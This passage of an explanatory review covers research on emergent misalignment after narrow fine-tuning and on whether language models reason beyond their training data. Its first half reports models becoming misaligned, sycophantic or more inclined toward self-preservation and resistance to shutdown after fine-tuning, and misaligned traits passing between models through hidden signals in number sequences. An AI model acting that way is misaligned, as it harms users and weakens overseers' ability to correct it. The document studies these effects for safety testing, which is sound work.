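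The removal experiment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, leaving nothing to generalise, so it is weaker evidence than those numbers suggest. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of intent in the model's answers. Training on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the same code presented as educational gave 4.5% to 8.0%. His results come from a single model that had already been trained as an assistant, so they can't show that the directions came from pretraining.

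### Closeness to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads to questions that the original model represents similarly to the training data, and they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. For 822 questions from real chatbot users, they measured the distance between the original model's activation for each question and its average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the best layer, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

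Misalignment depended on the format of the training data as well as its content. Changing the format but keeping the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The direction in activation space that marks misalignment in a model trained on medical advice was similar to the one in a model trained on financial advice (cosine 0.77), but unrelated to the one in a model trained on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

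These results are strong evidence against a single universal evil persona, but not against several personas, or one whose influence depends on the question. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and that the mixture for insecure code was the most distinctive. Some other findings don't fit either explanation neatly. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the harmful examples produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while another selection of the same size produced 20%.

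A persona can also spread without any visible sign in the data. GPT-4o became misaligned after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers with evil associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment that removed all sequences with such numbers, and misalignment could still pass from one model to the other.

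### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues used a line to relate how often a model shows a trait in the training domain to how often it shows that trait in another domain. They studied unsafe advice and excessive agreement with the user (sycophancy) in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To test the line's predictions, they fitted it to four models, then predicted the trait's frequency in the other domain for the fifth model from its frequency in the training domain. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both.

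In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the forecast was worse than always guessing the held-out model's average. The lowest published R² was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B trained on dangerous sports advice and tested on cooking. That model's unsafe answers about cooking varied little between training runs, so even moderate errors gave a very low R².

When changing the learning rate or penalising large weights made the trait spread less, the model had usually also learned it less well. Restricting training to the last three layers changed this relationship between learning and spread. Among pairs of models that gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain, the model trained in its last three layers usually gave less of it elsewhere than the one trained in its first three, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

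Zhao and colleagues predicted how far a fine-tuned behaviour would spread from one system prompt to others, rather than from one topic to others. A system prompt is a standing instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", that developers often place before the user's question. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, including mentions of goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activation from its value with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved the activation, the more the new behaviour was limited to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

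They then tested whether the distance was a cause. They first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt, which brought the activations closer together. After they trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt, its sycophancy under that prompt and under other prompts differed by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the first step. This supports their explanation, but the first step also made the answers more alike, and that alone may be enough to spread the behaviour.

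### Predicting which other traits change

A harder problem is predicting whether training on one trait will change another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues measured 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and claims of sentience, in three models (*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, 2026). They fine-tuned each model on 50 examples of one trait, measured the change in all the others, and compared many ways to forecast these changes.

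| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| A system prompt that asks the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
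| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |
| The effect of the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

The first row shows that much of the spread is common to different models, although all three were trained on the same examples and may have learned the same incidental features. The forecast in the second row is one of the better ones, even though it doesn't take into account which trait the researchers trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average change closely followed the difference between the model and its base version, which was not trained as an assistant. Part of the spread may therefore come from fine-tuning undoing earlier training, whatever the new examples contain.

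Training for some desirable traits also raised undesirable ones in all three models. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what correlations between traits in humans predicted. Training them to claim sentience raised self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona explanation is roughly right but far from complete. It doesn't explain, for example, why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait have different side effects. The study ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so it is unclear how much of the unpredicted change depends on the random seed.

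People also find it difficult to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues gave AI researchers samples from 64 datasets with known side effects, many of them chosen to be hard to foresee, and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier language model in 86%. Random guessing would score 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. Always answering "resistance to being shut down" would have scored 67%, because that share of the datasets increased it. That answer also accounted for many of the model's correct ones. When only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

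### Safety tests that cover some situations

If none of 300 answers to randomly chosen questions is harmful, we can be 95% confident that the true rate for questions of that kind is below about 1%. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of question. For example, some of Betley and colleagues' models seemed aligned on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code, which resembled their training data. A safety test after fine-tuning should therefore include questions in the format of the new data as well as ordinary ones. Since harmless training can also increase harmful traits, Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

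The result of a safety test also depends on the definition of harm. When Mukherjee and colleagues graded the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs by two sets of criteria, 25.4% counted as unsafe under one and 4.3% under the other.

Activations may reveal a change that the tests miss. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the data were bad, the toxic persona feature rose, but their tests found no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, they had identified the feature using questions that already provoked misaligned answers. Without those questions, they could still narrow the search to the 100 features that rose most on the fine-tuning data, but they did not test whether anyone could tell which of the 100 affected the model's behaviour.

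## Whether language models can reason beyond their training data

Nobody can inspect all of the data that large language models are pretrained on, so it is hard to settle whether the models can solve problems unlike anything in those data. In May 2026 Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told *Nature* that a year earlier people had suspected a fundamental obstruction meant that "LLMs could never go beyond their training data". He called the progress since then incredible (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*).

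### The argument that models only interpolate

The case for such an obstruction has four premises:

- Training adjusts a model to predict the next token in a finite collection of text.
- The model therefore learns only statistical patterns in that text.
- Those patterns are reliable only inside the region that the training data cover.
- Discoveries lie outside that region.

If all four premises are true, a language model cannot make discoveries. The premise about next-token prediction describes pretraining correctly, though developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards. The premise about patterns is true only if "pattern" is broad enough to include procedures, such as the one for adding long numbers, which works for numbers that no text contains. The last two premises support the conclusion only if "outside" means the same thing in both.

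| Meaning of "outside" | Example | Do models succeed there? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training text word for word | Almost any long answer | Routinely |
| Outside the convex hull of the training data | Almost any new input with many dimensions | Often |
| A new sequence of familiar steps | Nine operations in a row, after training on at most five | Depends on the training |
| A result that nobody had found | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Sometimes |
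| A step unlike any in the training data | Hard to identify | Unknown |

Language models often succeed on problems whose exact wording is absent from their training data or that lie outside its convex hull. If "outside the training data" means either of these, the premise that models are unreliable there is false. If it means requiring a step unlike any in the training data, models may well fail, but a discovery might not need such a step.

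Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) formalise the argument in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They define a task as beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or information newer than the training data. They predict that performance collapses on such tasks, and that larger models, more data and better prompts cannot prevent this.

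The researchers tested a GPT-5.2-class model on one electrical circuit, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. The model wrote programs to generate artificial measurements, which the researchers compared with real ones. Real voltage and current readings each contain their own noise, so they departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms. The artificial readings departed from it by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, a rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the others. When the researchers supplied the full experimental procedure, the artificial voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect.

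These are real mistakes, but they are weak evidence for a general limit. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the circuit lies outside the hull of the training data. Even if it does, nearly everything else does too, so the hull cannot explain why the model failed at this task and succeeds at others. The condition about later information is sound, but it applies to people too, since nobody can know how noisy a sensor is without measuring it or reading about it. OpenAI had newer models by the time the paper appeared in November 2026, and results from a single circuit are little evidence about them.

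### Reasoning that breaks on letter puzzles

In a controlled experiment, researchers write all the training data themselves, so they know exactly what is new to the model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their puzzles used two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The researchers trained models from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, to apply two operations in a row.

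The models solved 100% of new puzzles with familiar pairs of operations. After training on three of the four pairs, they solved 0.01% of puzzles with the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. They wrote the intermediate steps correctly every time but almost always got the final answer wrong. In another test, they trained on the two different operations in one order and had to apply them in reverse. They got every final answer right, although all their written steps were wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could keep using the familiar one.

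Changes in length and format also caused errors. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and they tended to write steps of the length seen in training. Inserting a stray token into the question lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The training data may explain the failure on the fourth pair. In the three training pairs, moving a letter to the end was always combined with the alphabet shift, so a model could learn to combine them without using the instruction for both steps. The pairs form a concept grid with four cells, one of them missing, and training on so few combinations does little to make a network treat each operation separately. The model learned the new pair quickly after further training in which only about 0.015% of the examples showed it.

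Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the puzzles, so the problem isn't limited to tiny networks. But fine-tuning a large model on two operations gives it the same narrow data to learn from. Frontier models are trained on a huge variety of problems, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a question is from such a model's training data, which is undisclosed.

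They also prove a bound:

```
test loss ≤ training loss + 2B·TV + sampling term
```

Here B is the largest possible loss. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same set of inputs. If the two distributions have no inputs in common, TV is 1 and the right-hand side exceeds B. The bound then rules out no possible loss, so the loss could still be low.

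### A long chain of familiar steps

A model can do well even when the total variation distance (TV) between its training and test distributions is 1. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on sequences of five operations, such as reversing a string of symbols or removing duplicates. They tested it on longer sequences than any in the fine-tuning data and averaged the results over three training runs.

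| Length of training sequences | 3 steps | 9 steps | 9 steps, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8% | 22.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 90.4% | 5.7% |

The models in the last column learned to give the answer without writing any steps, so they had to learn the whole calculation at once. A model that writes its steps can apply the same rule repeatedly. It reads the current string and the remaining operations, carries out one operation, and writes the result for the next step, so each step can be familiar even though the whole sequence is new.

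Liang and colleagues prove that the loss on the whole task is then limited by the losses on its steps:

```
loss on the whole task ≤ (B·k / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)
```

T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens written per step, and R_i is the average loss on step i when all earlier steps are correct. The factor in front does not grow with T. The proof uses the fact that a final answer can be wrong only if some step was wrong, and that the first wrong step always starts from a correct state. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step. Liang and colleagues also construct a task in which the loss grows in proportion to this sum, so no better general guarantee of this form exists.

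In the simplest case, a model's errors are independent and it cannot correct them. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task without error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 90%. A small improvement per step can therefore make a long task feasible, even if the model learns no new kind of step.

In the experiment, accuracy fell faster than this calculation predicts. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step problems. With the same reliability per step, it would have solved 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved only 22.3%. Individual steps must have become harder in longer problems, perhaps because the list of remaining operations was longer than any in training. Another theorem in the paper covers this situation by adding a term for each step whose inputs differ from the training inputs.

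The written steps also have to contain everything needed for the next step. When Liang and colleagues left the remaining operations and the current input out of the written record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. In another test, one operation appeared only in single-step training examples. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was restricted. The greater variety of operations and the explicit record probably account for much of the difference from Zhao and colleagues' results.

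### When more context makes a wrong rule easier

Written steps can also mislead a model, because earlier steps stay in its context and may contain irrelevant clues. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model read the full record of its previous steps. Another solved each inner expression in a fresh context and passed back only the answer.

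Both models were almost perfect on records up to the training limit of 595 tokens. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times that limit, the model with the full record was right 24.5% of the time, and the one with isolated contexts was right 99.3% of the time. Even the isolated version's accuracy fell to 76.4% on records more than five times the limit, where some of the separate contexts were longer than any in training.

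To find out what the full-record model had learned, Yang and colleagues made a value from deep inside the expression always equal the final answer during training. When they broke this link, the model gave the right answer in only 7.0% of test cases. It copied the value in 92.7%, so anyone who knew about the link could have predicted most of its wrong answers. The isolated model, which could not see the value, was right in 87.3%.

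Yang and colleagues prove that a model with the full record needs at most a constant factor more weights to represent the correct rule, so the extra context does little harm on new examples from the training distribution. But they write that "seeing more can make the wrong rule easier to learn", because a learner that prefers the simplest rule consistent with its data may copy a visible value instead of calculating it.

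The exact percentages won't carry over to frontier models, because their training data is far more varied and a false clue is less likely to work every time. The same problem could still occur wherever a clue is reliable in training. Many current systems give subtasks their own contexts, but a person or the model itself must decide what to include in each context.

### What checking and search add

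The 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly applies only if nobody catches an error. Suppose a checker detects nine out of ten wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and the model tries again after each rejection. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly rises to 90%.

A checker can also test whole solutions. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 attempts will include at least one success with probability 99.3%. The model's most likely output can be wrong, as long as a correct solution comes up occasionally and the checker recognises it. Evidence about a model's typical answer therefore doesn't establish a limit on what the model and a checker can find together. Liang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this kind of search or reinforcement learning.

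People can check a model's output. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimisation method from 1983 always converges. The model repeatedly produced incorrect proofs that began with useful steps. Ryu kept the correct parts and included them in the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof a few days later.

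Language models can also check proofs, but Castelvecchi reports that they miss many errors and object to some correct steps. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is much safer because a computer checks every step of a proof, so a long search for a proof can rely on it.

### Problems with no published solution

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof tested models on research problems with unpublished solutions. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, eleven mathematicians chose ten problems they had already solved and gave entrants a week. They first tested the problems on language models to make sure the answers were not in the training data. Even so, a partial proof of one problem turned up in an archived copy of an organiser's own website. Quanta Magazine reports that models solved more than half of the problems, with varying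 amounts of human help.

It can be hard to establish that nobody has solved an obscure problem. In the months before First Proof, AI tools helped settle about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though Scientific American notes that they did so mostly by finding solutions already in the literature. One of these solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. There is no such doubt about famous problems, because people would have noticed a published proof.

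On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records further successful checks, including one of a 76,000-line version.

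Alpöge did much more than pose the question. He had prepared for the problem since his student days. He started from a simplified setting that contained two different ideas, and guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. The proof adapts an older argument by Stepanov for a related problem, which depends on a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, a known operation, and making the chain about √X long for a sum over numbers up to X. By Alpöge's account, Claude far outpaced him towards the end, and he released the proof before he had mastered all of its mathematics.

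The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was proved in the same month, with less human guidance on the mathematics, as far as the published accounts show. It concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial's value varies enough, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. The threshold for "noticeable" depends on the polynomial's degree and not on the number of variables. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's own research system found the proof by running copies of a non-public Anthropic model, and that a complete Lean version exists.

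Here too, the AI's proof followed earlier work by people. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that he and Andris Ambainis had already shown that the conjecture would rule out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most inputs. He had also blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. The Lean version of the new proof removes the risk of such an error.

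These proofs show that a model can help produce a correct result that was not in its training data, but they do not show how often it will succeed. Anthropic says that when Claude was asked earlier to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it produced only a lesser result. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine in the spring of 2026 that AI's successes were scattered "among a big sea of unreported failures".

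### Do proofs only recombine known steps?

A defender of the interpolation argument can reply, with some truth, that these proofs merely combine steps from the training data. In May 2026, Castelvecchi wrote that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature, and Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof lists the published results that the proof uses.

The strength of the reply depends on what counts as a step. Every Lean proof applies a few fixed rules, and the Riemann proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. If each application of a rule counts as a step, no proof contains a new step, whoever wrote it. If whole theorems count as steps, most human proofs are also recombinations.

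The reply also leaves out the hardest part, choosing the combination. With 10,000 known results, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20, and almost all of them are useless. The training data do not list the useful sequences for an unsolved problem. A model that finds one must have learned to choose steps that tend to help in situations it was not trained on. This is generalisation beyond the data in an important sense, even if each step appears in the data.

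Some of the combinations also differed from earlier attempts. Erdős problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Castelvecchi reports that specialists had begun by translating it into probability theory. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve it without that translation, and its approach surprised the specialists.

Other results are harder to describe as recombination. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

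Models can also reach conclusions that contradict common expert opinion. The number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and in November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues saying they were extremely confident that ω was 2. A model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have answered 2.

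Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof without new observations. The proof checker Lean could not have supplied Kimuya and colleagues' model with the amount of noise a real sensor produces. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that models can solve problems where each check requires an experiment.

### Whether a published test stays new

A benchmark that is off-distribution when it appears can become familiar within a few months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart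 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Keeping test environments secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but it doesn't keep the type of task unfamiliar. Once the design is public, developers can build many similar environments and train on them. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% could come from such training, from better general reasoning or from both, and the scores alone don't show which.

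The previous version of the test followed a similar course. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Scores were low again when the next version appeared, partly because the designers choose tasks that are difficult for current models. The low scores therefore don't show by themselves that models learn each format without becoming more general. First-attempt scores on a range of newly designed tests would be better evidence.

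The same model scored 70.3% and 100% with different systems around it. A model's performance in an unfamiliar environment depends partly on that surrounding system, so a low score in one setup does not establish a limit of the model itself.

### Failures on easy questions

Models that help to prove famous conjectures can still get questions wrong that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collects 544 such questions, built from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

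Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of five independent tries is right on all five only 86% of the time. The lower score on the stricter measure therefore shows that a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model will handle the same kind of question reliably, but it doesn't necessarily show that the variants were less familiar than the original questions.

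Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. A model that misreads a picture can reason correctly from a false premise, and more reasoning steps will not recover what it missed unless it looks at the picture again.
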